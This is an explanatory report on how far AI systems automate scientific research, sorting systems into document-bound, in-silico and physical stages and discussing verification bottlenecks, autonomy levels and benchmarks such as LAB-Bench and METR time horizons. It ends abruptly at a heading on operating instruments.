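# How far AI has automated research on documents, on computers and in the laboratory

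## The three stages and how to tell them apart

Automated research is the use of AI systems to do parts of a scientist's work, such as reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, running experiments, analysing the results and writing them up. Most current systems use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model becomes an agent when developers give it a goal, tools such as a search engine or a programming environment, and the ability to take many steps towards the goal. An AI scientist is a system of one or more agents that carries out several steps of research, from question to result.

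People use "AI scientist" loosely. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) applied the term to Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute that does research on AI itself. Conference reviewers accepted three of Carl's four papers, on which people had helped to varying degrees, without knowing what Carl was. In the same article, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute doubted that such a system takes part in science at all, because he regards science as a shared human practice. In R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*, Ashu Singhal, co-founder of the laboratory-software company Benchling, said of the term, "It's being defined in a ton of different ways." He believes that science has to happen in the physical world, though a system that studies AI, like Carl, doesn't need a laboratory.

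That disagreement suggests sorting the systems by whether they test ideas against existing documents, through experiments run on a computer, or through experiments on physical matter. This three-way division has no named author and is used here for convenience. Other people have sorted the same systems differently.

### One question at each stage

Suppose the question is whether a drug that regulators have already approved for some other disease could treat liver scarring.

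In document-bound research, the AI system reads and writes texts but gathers no new evidence. It would search the literature on how scars form in the liver, look up approved drugs that act on the cells involved, and produce a ranked list of candidates with citations. It might add a laboratory protocol for testing the top candidate. Even if the list is excellent, all its information about the drugs comes from experiments that other people did.

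A system doing in-silico research gets its evidence by running code, simulations, data analyses or formal proof checks. It might download measurements of gene activity from scarred and healthy livers and compute which drugs push the scarred pattern back towards the healthy one. It might simulate how a drug molecule binds to a protein, or compare the hospital records of patients who took the drug with those of patients who did not. Nobody knows the answer before the code runs, and the answer can contradict the hypothesis.

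In physical research, the system directs instruments or robots that act on matter and return measurements. A robot would add the drug to cultured liver cells and measure how much scar protein they make, and the software would use the measurement to pick the next dose or drug. This is a closed loop, in which the system uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. Closed loops also occur on computers, as when a program adjusts a simulation, reads the outcome and adjusts it again. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and automated equipment performs them in a closed loop. Even a clear result in cultured cells would not show whether the drug helps patients.

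### The sorting rule and some hard cases

Real systems mix these activities, since a laboratory robot needs a plan and plans usually start from the literature. We therefore assign each system to the most demanding stage at which it gathers evidence itself. We rank reading as the least demanding, followed by computation and then physical experiment.

The word "itself" matters most, because a system that writes a flawless protocol for the liver-cell experiment and hands it to a technician is still document-bound, whatever the technician finds. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that read papers, propose hypotheses and criticise one another's proposals, is also document-bound. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, reports that Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia and that some of them worked in laboratory tests. The tests took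 place afterwards and outside the system, so their success does not move Co-Scientist to the physical stage.

Some cases need more thought.

If a model writes a mathematical proof in ordinary prose and a mathematician reads it, the work is document-bound. If the model writes the proof in Lean, a formal language with software that checks every step, and repairs the proof when the software reports an error, the work is in-silico. The checker's verdict counts as evidence because the proof can fail the check, even though the check doesn't test anything about the physical world. The difference matters in practice because, as Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, a survey led from MIT, a model can write what reads like a coherent argument while leaving out or inventing steps, and the gap may show only when someone tries to formalise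 it.

A system that **re-analyses an existing dataset** is doing in-silico research, because the analysis yields a result that appears in no document. The age of the data can make the work look document-bound, but that label fits only a system that does something like copying a figure out of a published table. Existing data can still be insufficient to settle a question. BioDSA-1K, a set of test problems that Beneventano and colleagues discuss, includes biomedical hypotheses that the available data can neither support nor refute, and the correct output for these is that the question remains open.

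**A robot that follows a fixed script.** Imagine an AI system that starts a pipetting routine written by a chemist and collects the measurements in the morning. The evidence is physical, so the stage is physical. What the system lacks is any choice about what to do, and that is a matter of autonomy. (If no AI system has any part in the work, it is ordinary laboratory automation.)

In a clinical trial, doctors prescribe the drug, nurses take blood samples and patients experience the effects. A system that drafts the trial's protocol is therefore document-bound, and one that analyses its data or simulates a trial is in-silico. *Artificial Intelligence for In Silico Clinical Trials* (2022) reviews such simulations, which treat no patients but can help researchers design real trials more efficiently. To count as physical research, a system would have to direct the dosing and measuring itself.

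Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments* describes programs that decide which components a physics experiment should have and how to connect them. Older methods only tuned the settings of a layout that people had fixed. The programs have proposed particle detectors and gravitational-wave detectors, among other things, generally by searching through simulations. Physicists later built some of the proposals, but the programs still count as in-silico because the evidence that guided their search came from the simulator.

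The rule is least satisfying when a person carries out the physical step in the middle of the loop. Singhal told R&D World that Benchling's own AI scientist designs a method, drafts the notebook entry, pauses while a human does the bench work, and resumes when the data come back. Although its next step depends on a new physical measurement, under the rule the system counts as document-bound if it only reads the results, and as in-silico if it runs an analysis on them. One can fairly object that this understates what the system does, but the alternative is worse, because any chatbot would count as doing physical research as soon as its user reported back from the laboratory.

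### Stage and autonomy level

The stages differ in where the evidence comes from. A system's stage does not determine its autonomy level, which is how much of the deciding, doing and checking people hand over to it.

A survey of the field, *AutoResearch AI* (2026), grades the automation of research on a scale from L0 to L4. At L0 people do everything. At L1 people lead and AI helps with bounded tasks such as searching or drafting. At L2 the AI system carries out substantial parts of the work, but people verify the results and decide whether to accept them. At L3 the system would lead, and people would supervise and deal with exceptions. At L4 it would complete ordinary research without needing people, although institutions might still audit it. The survey splits L2 into systems that execute single bounded steps, systems that work through several steps with human steering, and systems that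 run a whole pipeline whose output people then verify. It conservatively gives each system the lowest level consistent with what the system has demonstrated.

The grid below combines those levels with the three stages. The levels are the survey's; the rows follow from the sorting rule.

| | L1: assists | L2: single steps | L2: several steps, human steering | L2: whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
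| Document-bound | PaperQA2 | | Co-Scientist | |
| In-silico | | OpenHands | | The AI Scientist |
| Physical | | Coscientist, A-Lab | | |

PaperQA2 answers questions from scientific papers and links its answers to the sources. OpenHands is a coding agent that is useful in research but wasn't designed to act as a scientist. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, proposes machine learning experiments, runs them and writes the paper. Coscientist (no relation to Google's Co-Scientist) connects a language model to search, code and automated chemistry equipment. A-Lab, in Berkeley, uses robots to make inorganic materials. An empty cell means only that none of these six systems belongs there.

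The two physical systems sit further to the left than The AI Scientist. They work at the more demanding stage but cover less of the research process. Beneventano and colleagues note that A-Lab goes from making a material to measuring it without human intervention during the run. An agent interprets the results and proposes what to try next. A student is still on call. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a graduate student getting an alert in the night, logging in from bed, checking the laboratory's cameras and trying to fix the problem.

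The table has no column for L3 or L4 because there would be little to put in it. *AutoResearch AI* finds only limited evidence of mature L3 and treats L4 as a theoretical upper bound. It attributes this to systems having improved much faster at searching, drafting and coding than at rejecting their own weak results.

The checking in "deciding, doing and checking" includes both validation and oversight. Validation means finding out whether a research claim is true. It needs a verifier, which is any procedure that tells whether a candidate result is right, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a laboratory assay. Oversight is the human power to see, approve, correct and stop what a system does. Either can exist without the other. The proof checker Lean can validate a proof with nobody supervising. A chemist can watch a robot's every movement and still accept a wrong result because a bottle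 was mislabelled.

Review by another model does not validate a result either. Several AI scientist systems include "reviewer" agents that criticise a draft, and Beneventano and colleagues accept that this improves the text. A reviewer agent can flag a claim that looks unsupported, but it cannot determine from the draft whether the experiment ran correctly. That check requires evidence from outside the text, whether data, code, a formal proof or an experimental outcome.

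### Why the stages are not a history

The three stages (documents, computers, laboratories) are not in chronological order, because some systems automated research on computers and in the laboratory well before large language models existed. BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s that Jedlička describes, was an early in-silico system that searched for simple numerical laws relating two variables. The early robot scientist Adam ran cycles of laboratory experiments, and Gower (2024) counts two decades of such machines. These systems were narrow. Adam, for example, tested hypotheses in one tightly structured setting and could not have taken on a question about liver scarring.

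Even among recent systems, the order does not hold. Coscientist and A-Lab date from 2023, and The AI Scientist and PaperQA2 from 2024. Reading widely across the literature came late because it required language models, whereas a robot with a small, well-defined search space did not. Language models have broadened what a system can attempt at each stage.

### How others sort the same systems

Many surveys classify AI systems by the steps of the research workflow they perform. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) uses six steps, from literature review to the finished paper, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) uses eight. These schemes show which parts of the job a system does, but experiments are a single step in them, whether run in a simulator or a laboratory.

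Other authors draw the line between digital and physical work. *Airalogy* (2025) contrasts computer science, where an AI system can test an idea by writing and running code, with the natural sciences, where it may propose a protocol but be unable to carry it out. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a plan to extend a research system called BLAZE by granting it access to physical equipment in stages. This plan is perhaps the closest published match to the three-way division, but its first stage combines literature review, code and simulation. It therefore doesn't distinguish a system that has read about a drug from one that has run an analysis that could have counted against the drug.

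Besides its levels, *AutoResearch AI* distinguishes four ways of executing experiments. Code-native systems write and run programs. Tool-orchestrated systems call on specialised scientific software and databases. Laboratory-robotic systems drive instruments, and human-gated systems stop at checkpoints where an expert approves, changes or blocks the next action. Code-native and tool-orchestrated execution mostly fall under in-silico research, and laboratory-robotic execution is physical research. Human-gated execution can occur at any of the three stages, because it describes who controls the work, not what the work is done on. The survey's clearest example is Co-Scientist, which is document-bound. A robot that waits for a chemist's approval before each run would also qualify, but the three stages would class it as physical research whether or not it waited.

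Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists*, propose six levels for an "autonomous generalist scientist", from 0 (no AI) to 5 (a system that surpasses human researchers and needs no human involvement). Their scale ties autonomy to the environment a system works in. A level 2 system works in virtual environments under significant human oversight, and systems from level 3 upwards work in physical environments too. This suits their aim of a machine that can do everything, but it describes existing systems poorly. The AI Scientist could never rise above level 2, however little help it needed, because it has no robot. A-Lab has robots and so meets a condition of level 3, which Zhang and colleagues compare to an undergraduate or master's student, even though it does only one kind of chemistry. The grid above therefore separates autonomy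 from environment.

Jedlička sorts AI by its role in research into four types: specialised scientific AI, assistants, agents, and hybrid experimental systems that join AI to laboratory robots. He acknowledges that the types overlap. Hybrid systems could count as agents, but he thinks they deserve their own class because they cross from computation into the physical world, the same boundary that separates in-silico from physical research. His typology distinguishes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised tool for predicting the shapes of proteins, from The AI Scientist, an agent that attempts a whole study. The three stages sort only by evidence, so they class both as in-silico.

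The most searching alternative is that of Beneventano and colleagues, who sort by what they call the bottleneck verifier, the mechanism that ultimately decides whether a paper's main claims stand. They distinguish four regimes:

- formal proof, where a checker gives an exact verdict once someone has translated the claim into its language;
- code and data, where the system can rerun its own analysis;
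- physical science done through simulators or instruments, whose readings stand in for the scientific conclusion without settling it;
- open-ended biology and medicine, where the decisive test lies outside the system and is slow and expensive.

Compared with these regimes, the in-silico stage seems too broad. It includes both a proof that a checker has confirmed beyond reasonable doubt and a simulation of a drug binding to a protein, which may or may not resemble what happens in a liver. The regimes, however, group together a system that reads papers and names a drug for liver scarring and a system whose robots have tested that drug on cells. Both fall under biology and medicine, because the claim that the drug works in patients needs the same clinical trial in either case. The three stages separate them because only the second system has produced new evidence.

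## Why an idea is cheaper to test on a computer than in a laboratory

A programmer can check whether a program sorts a list correctly by running it, which takes less than a second. To test whether a drug reduces liver scarring, a biologist has to obtain the drug, grow liver cells, treat them, wait, and measure the scar protein, and even then learns only how the drug affects cells in a dish. This difference underlies a common prediction that automated research will advance fastest where results can be checked cheaply, quickly and reliably.

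Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores each attempt, and the scores determine how the model changes. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the ease of verifying solutions to it. (This is a rule of thumb, since neither quantity has a unit.) Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, treats verifiability as the best predictor of what AI can learn to do well. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy wrote that the training environment must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (attempts can be scored). A coding exercise meets all three conditions. The liver-cell experiment meets them poorly, because every attempt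 uses up fresh cells, few attempts fit into a month, and the reward is a noisy measurement.

The same difference affects a finished system that is searching for an answer. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a 2026 preprint by Marinka Zitnik and four co-authors, compares biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a system can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, often as soon as it has generated it. In those fields, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Biomedical tests are slow and costly, and their results are only partly informative, which would be a problem even if the tests were free. If a drug fails to reduce scarring in cultured cells, the hypothesis may be wrong, but the dose may also have been too low or the cells unhealthy, and the system can't determine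 which from that result alone.

### The validation bottleneck

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made hypotheses and candidate solutions abundant and fairly cheap, but not tests, which in most sciences still depend on physical work and on institutions such as peer review. Mathematics and computer science are the main exceptions, because their tests can run on a computer. Elsewhere, the essay treats even the top-scoring candidates from a computer search as leads, so somebody still has to make a promising catalyst and measure it. Automated laboratories help, but they are expensive, suit only some fields, and cannot make cells grow faster. The essay concludes that in most disciplines the gap between proposing and testing is widening.

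The essay recommends that governments pay for more AI and more automated laboratories. Google DeepMind has an interest in this because it sells AI and invests in automated laboratories. But the essay's central claim follows from simple accounting. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI-driven discovery, considers a system that verifies every candidate it generates. If generating a candidate costs *g* and verifying it costs *v*, a budget *B* covers *B*/(*g* + *v*) candidates. If generating a candidate costs $1 and verifying it costs $1,000, a budget of $100,000 covers 99 candidates. If generation becomes free, the same budget covers 100.

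Agrawal, McHale and Oettl reach a related conclusion by dividing research into stages. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), *AI in Science*, the productivity of research is a product of four terms:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that a team comes up with a research question in a given period, β measures how well it finds an idea for answering the question, γ is the chance that a given test succeeds, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run per unit of time. A very low value for any of these terms holds down their product.

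Doubling any term in the formula doubles the product, but some terms have more room to grow than others. Neither α nor γ can rise above 1, so a team that already has a usable question half the time can at most double α. The number of tests, δ, has no such ceiling in principle. Agrawal and colleagues point out that in machine learning research, testing a design can mean simply running code, and a cluster of computers can run thousands of experiments a day. In materials science, someone has to synthesise and characterise each compound, so δ stays low however good the questions and designs become.

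Some evidence suggests that work is shifting as the argument implies. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Cavalli (2024), which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived, to validate and interpret its predictions. One would expect this if better predictions give a laboratory more things worth testing.

### Illustration 1: a screen before the bench

The numbers in this illustration and the next two are invented, and serve only to show how the argument works.

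Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and a laboratory can test 50 a month. The system first screens the hypotheses on a computer, keeping 80% of the true ones and rejecting 90% of the false ones. This leaves 135 for the laboratory, 40 true and 95 false, so about 30% are true. A screen that rejected 99% of the false ones would leave the same 40 true hypotheses but only 9 or 10 false ones, so about 81% would be true.

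| | Sent to the laboratory | Share true | Months of testing | True hypotheses confirmed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 1,000 | 5% | 20 | 2.5 |
| Rejects 90% of the false | 135 | 30% | 2.7 | 15 |
| Rejects 99% of the false | about 50 | 81% | 1 | 40 |

(The last two columns assume that the laboratory never errs.)

If the system produces 10,000 hypotheses of the same quality, the weaker screen passes 1,350 of them, which is 27 months of laboratory work. The laboratory still confirms about 15 true ones a month, so the extra hypotheses only lengthen the queue. The monthly yield rises with a screen that rejects more false hypotheses, with better hypotheses, or with a bigger laboratory.

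A proof checker is a screen that rejects every invalid proof, so formal mathematics needs no laboratory. Other fields have nothing comparable, and review by another language model is no substitute. An imperfect screen can also reject a good candidate, a problem that *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) stresses in its study of how to use scarce expert time. The two screens above each reject ten true hypotheses, which hardly matters when there are 50. If only one of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, each screen would have a one in five chance of rejecting it.

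The calculation also treats the hypotheses as independent, which they may not be. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that all the projects in a portfolio can look plausible yet rest on the same mistaken assumption. If all 1,000 liver hypotheses are based on the wrong cause of scarring, there may be no true ones for the screen to find. The paper therefore recommends that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could disprove the assumptions behind the rest of the programme.

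Some laboratories can run far more than 50 tests a month. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that design aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a chosen target. The laboratory tests about 1,000 designs per round and returns a measurement for each one. When the measurements showed that many designs were also sticking to the wrong targets, the agents worked out why from the sequencing data and switched to other structures. A laboratory with that capacity could test the whole list in this illustration in a single round, without screening it first. The bottleneck therefore depends on the assay as well as on the stage. A physical test that handles many samples at once can cost little per hypothesis, though it still takes far longer than a compiler to return a result.

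### Illustration 2: speeding up part of a project

Suppose thinking (reading, planning, analysing and writing) takes 30% of a project's time and experiments take the other 70%. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the thinking takes 3% of the original time and the whole project takes 73%, so the project is 1.37 times faster (1/0.73). If the thinking took no time at all, the project would be 1.43 times faster.

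Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Agrawal and colleagues report a calculation by the economist Chad Jones that has the same structure. In it, automating all cognitive labour, which is about a third of GDP, raises output by only 50%, because 1/(1 − 1/3) is 1.5.

In a field where thinking and coding take 90% of the time, making them ten times faster makes a project 5.3 times faster. This is one reason to expect AI to speed up research on software more than research on the liver, even if it is equally good at thinking about both.

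Robots can shorten some of the remaining 70%. Suppose handling, such as pipetting and moving plates, takes 40% of the project's original time, and waiting for cells to grow takes 30%. If robots make the handling ten times faster as well, the project runs 2.7 times faster. It then takes 37% of its original time, and most of that is spent waiting for cells to grow.

These estimates hold only if the project still needs the same experiments, which it may not. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) grants that physical experiments may continue to limit the pace of research, but argues that AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could match. If better planning halved the number of experiments, the original project would take 38% of its former time, about as large a gain as the robots brought. Improving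 the thinking can therefore save more than the 30% of the project's time that thinking took. How many experiments better planning actually saves would have to be measured.

### Illustration 3: a hundred steps

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that many discoveries depend on long chains of smaller steps, each of which needs validation. If an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

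Checking each step makes a correct result much more likely. If the check catches nine errors out of ten and the agent then repeats the step, undetected errors fall to roughly one step in a thousand, and the chance of a correct result rises to about 90%. When the steps are pieces of code, such checks often take almost no effort, because the program crashes or fails a test. In a laboratory, a mislabelled tube may go unnoticed until the final measurement, or even after it.

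Repeating a failed attempt also takes longer in a laboratory. An agent with a 37% success rate needs 2.7 complete attempts on average to succeed. That is less than three hours for a one-hour computation, but almost three months for a month-long experiment.

The 37% figure is not a forecast for real projects, because some errors are harmless, agents notice some of their mistakes later, and errors tend to cluster in the difficult steps instead of falling at random. But for some kinds of work, it is fair to assume that one error can ruin everything. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind's essayists that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate the whole output.

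### Easy to do and easy to check

A result that is hard to produce may be easy to check, and vice versa. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a proof-checking program then confirms in seconds. A language model can write a persuasive review of possible liver drugs in a minute, but a specialist may need days to check its sources, and only a clinical trial could show whether the drug it ranks first works in patients.

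A check that is easy to run may have taken a lot of work to create. Wei observes that preparation can make some tasks easier to verify, such as writing test cases for the exercises on a programming website. Checking another solution then takes almost no effort. Laboratories do similar preparation when they develop an assay, and mathematicians do so when they translate definitions into Lean.

Of the three stages, a language model can do document work most easily, because reading and writing text is what it does anyway. Work on a computer comes next and laboratory work last. Ease of checking gives a different order. The most easily checked results come from work on a computer, and documents may be the hardest to check. Predictions about automation often treat the two rankings as one, and the main objections to the theory arise where the rankings differ.

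### Passing the test without answering the question

A check that is easy to run tests one definite thing, which may not be what the researcher wanted to know. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do computational research, ranks eight kinds of check by how independent they are of the system being examined. From most to least independent, they are proof checkers; executable tests; physical measurements and simulators; citations; proxy scores, such as those from trained reward models; expert judgement; agreement among agents; and a model's own opinion. Experts rank below automatic tests because a system's output can mislead a person, whereas a proof checker rejects a wrong proof however well it is written.

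Even the top-ranked kind of check doesn't verify everything. A proof checker confirms that a proof supports its formal statement, but someone had to translate the original question into that statement, and the translation may have changed the question. Likewise, an equation can predict held-out data well and still be only one of many that fit. Ding and colleagues complain that when part of a result passes a strong check, people become more willing to believe the interpretation that comes with it.

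The part that a proof checker leaves unchecked may be much smaller than the whole. A mathematician who trusts the checker can skip a hundred pages of proof, but must still read the statement and its definitions, which take up perhaps a page.

Because computer tests are cheap, researchers can run many of them, and some false hypotheses will appear to succeed by chance. If a system tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 will pass. *OpenScientist*, an evaluation of an AI system for biomedical research, therefore calls for statistical correction and a full account of every computer experiment, including the failures. Readers often cannot get such an account. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records that outsiders would need to reproduce a run. The sample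 is small, and the survey treats its figures as indicative.

### When the simulation is wrong

A simulation tests a hypothesis against a model of the world, and the model can be wrong. Agrawal and colleagues describe how scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model that could screen a vast range of porous crystals for ones that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics then questioned whether the crystals it picked would bind carbon dioxide as predicted. A.J. Medford, one of the researchers, answered that the team had never set out to "conclusively identify new materials" and had wanted to try out more sophisticated techniques.

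His answer points to the best defence of simulation, which is that a screen only needs to improve the odds. The weaker screen in the first illustration passes more than twice as many false hypotheses as true ones, but it still multiplies the laboratory's yield by six. This defence holds only if a physical test follows. Physical tests are also needed to find out whether the screen rejects 90% of false hypotheses or 50%.

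The true rate is likely to be worse than the measured one, for two reasons. First, a search selects the highest-scoring candidates, which tend to include some that the simulator overrates. Second, many fast simulators are trained models. Ding and colleagues explain that such a model's confidence reflects how often it was right on cases resembling its training data, and that users cannot tell from it when a new case falls outside that range. New materials and drugs often fall outside it. The problem is milder where known physical laws or exact calculations constrain the answer, as in chip design, and the survey describes simulation as a strong check in such cases.

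### Claims that have no verifier

The third objection is that language models could read and write fluently early on, even though a literature review has no equivalent of a compiler to check it. If easy verification drives automation, research based on documents should lag.

A reader can easily check whether a cited paper exists and contains the claim attributed to it. Ding and colleagues regard this as a check on where a claim came from, not on whether it is true. A system might cite five genuine studies in favour of a liver drug and overlook that journals rarely publish negative results. A reader may have no way to check a prediction about an untried treatment, because nobody has run the trial that would settle it.

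The checking that readers can do also takes a lot of work in total. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) notes that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct it. By contrast, once a proof checker has accepted a formal proof, later readers can rely on that result or rerun the check with almost no effort.

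Researchers can check a claim drawn from documents by testing it in the laboratory, as they did with some of Co-Scientist's proposals. The test costs as much as it would for any other laboratory hypothesis, so working from documents saves money only on the proposal.

The theory therefore explains only where AI systems can improve quickly through practice and where their results deserve trust, which is where a cheap, reliable verifier exists. It does not explain where people will use them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an economic model of automation, predicts that when a task becomes cheap to do but stays expensive to check, users will have strong incentives not to wait for checks, so they will use unverified output and hidden errors will accumulate. In the model, slow feedback and scarce expertise make checking more expensive, and both apply to a ranked list of untested liver drugs.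 Heavy use of a system that works only with documents is therefore weak evidence that its conclusions are right.

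## Benchmarks and a randomized trial

Benchmarks and randomised trials are better evidence than usage. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, and a randomised trial compares people who work with AI to similar people who work without it. But many benchmarks lack a human score, and a result of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how a trained scientist would do on the same tasks. Designers also favour tasks that current systems fail, because a test that every system passes can't be used to rank them.

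### Finding and judging papers

LitQA2, a 2024 question set, tested whether a system could find a particular research paper and answer a question from its full text, as PaperQA2 does. It was part of LAB-Bench, a suite of multiple-choice biology tasks. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that AI systems have since come close to full marks, or outperformed people, on several parts of that suite.

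A harder successor to LAB-Bench has about 1,900 tasks. Its literature test, LitQA3, has 168 questions, and the system must write each answer instead of picking it from a list. Biologists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote the questions so that only one source would contain each answer. Across the suite, models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. The same models were tested on both, so the older format had overstated their ability to do realistic work.

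Web search helped models a great deal with LitQA3, but much less when the answer was in a figure, a supplementary file or a specialised database. Models read figures well when given the image, less well when given the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper first. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and Laurent and colleagues compare the models only with one another, not with people taking the same test.

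The suite also tests one part of evidence synthesis, the work of combining studies to answer a question. The test has 150 questions, based on studies that expert reviewers excluded from 100 systematic reviews in medicine. For each question, the system has to say why the reviewers rejected a given study. A system ranking drugs for liver scarring needs this skill, since one badly designed trial can put the wrong drug at the top. The answer key is the reviewers' justification, so a system that finds a different but valid flaw may lose the mark.

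### Machine-learning research

Reproducing a published paper is a natural test for a coding agent, because the paper states the result the code should produce. But *AI for Auto-Research* warns that generated code can run and still implement the wrong algorithm, so a grader has to check the method as well as the output.

In other tests, the AI has to improve a number instead of finding a fixed answer. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models a heavily optimised version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned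 out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 increased training speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had a model estimate the effort behind past improvements. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and the model would achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget, the model would achieve more. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, and a person would achieve a gain of about 1.3% with $3,300. METR regards the human figure as very uncertain, partly because most of the volunteers' time went into ideas that failed.

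### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR has a well-known chart comparing AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. People with relevant skills do each task against the clock, and each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

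P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)^β equals one quarter. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours. The model would fail half the time on 12-hour tasks, so nobody could rely on its results for tasks that long.

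*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of the leading models at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results showed that it was better than its predecessors but not by how much.

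METR responded in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

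Even an accurate horizon may not apply to ordinary research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that a test with mechanical scoring favours tidy tasks, and that AI companies' records of their own research show much shorter horizons. He finds that the horizon at 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Lee makes a similar point about office work, where people may disagree about what the task is or whether it was done well. These objections count against using the chart to predict when an AI system could run a research programme, but not against using it to measure performance on software tasks with clear goals, of which in-silico research contains many.

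### Writing and repairing protocols

A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. *K-Bench* (2026) traces tests of models' skill with protocols back to BioPlanner in 2023, which scored protocol planning, and BioLP-bench in 2024, which tested whether models could find errors planted in protocols. LABBench2 has 125 of these error-finding tasks. For example, an expert might change an incubation temperature and then ask what mistake would explain the failed experiment.

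Planted errors may not resemble the problems that scientists meet, so *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) built 149 tasks, with scoring guides, from changes that scientists had made to published protocols while using Benchling's laboratory software. At least two scientists with PhDs and bench experience reviewed each task. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did worse where the answer depended on expert judgment about the most likely fault or the best approach.

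An answer can earn most of its marks and still contain a fatal mistake, so a score of 59.2% does not mean that 59.2% of the revised protocols would work. The designers chose difficult tasks, and a language model graded the answers. No human experts took the test.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), a companion test, scores protocols more strictly. It asked models to plan molecular cloning, which means cutting and joining pieces of DNA to make a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy. In 50 of the 65 tasks, a simulator carried out the model's protocol step by step. The protocol passed only if every step was valid and the result was a single product with exactly the right sequence. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on these tasks, 27.0%. Models usually failed by making mistakes that a molecular biologist would normally anticipate, such as choosing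 two primers (short pieces of DNA that start DNA copying) that stick to each other. People also make errors in this work, so a model's pass rate should not be compared with 100%.

Astra solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once when given ten attempts at each. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify a successful one, which the simulator provides here.

### Operating instruments

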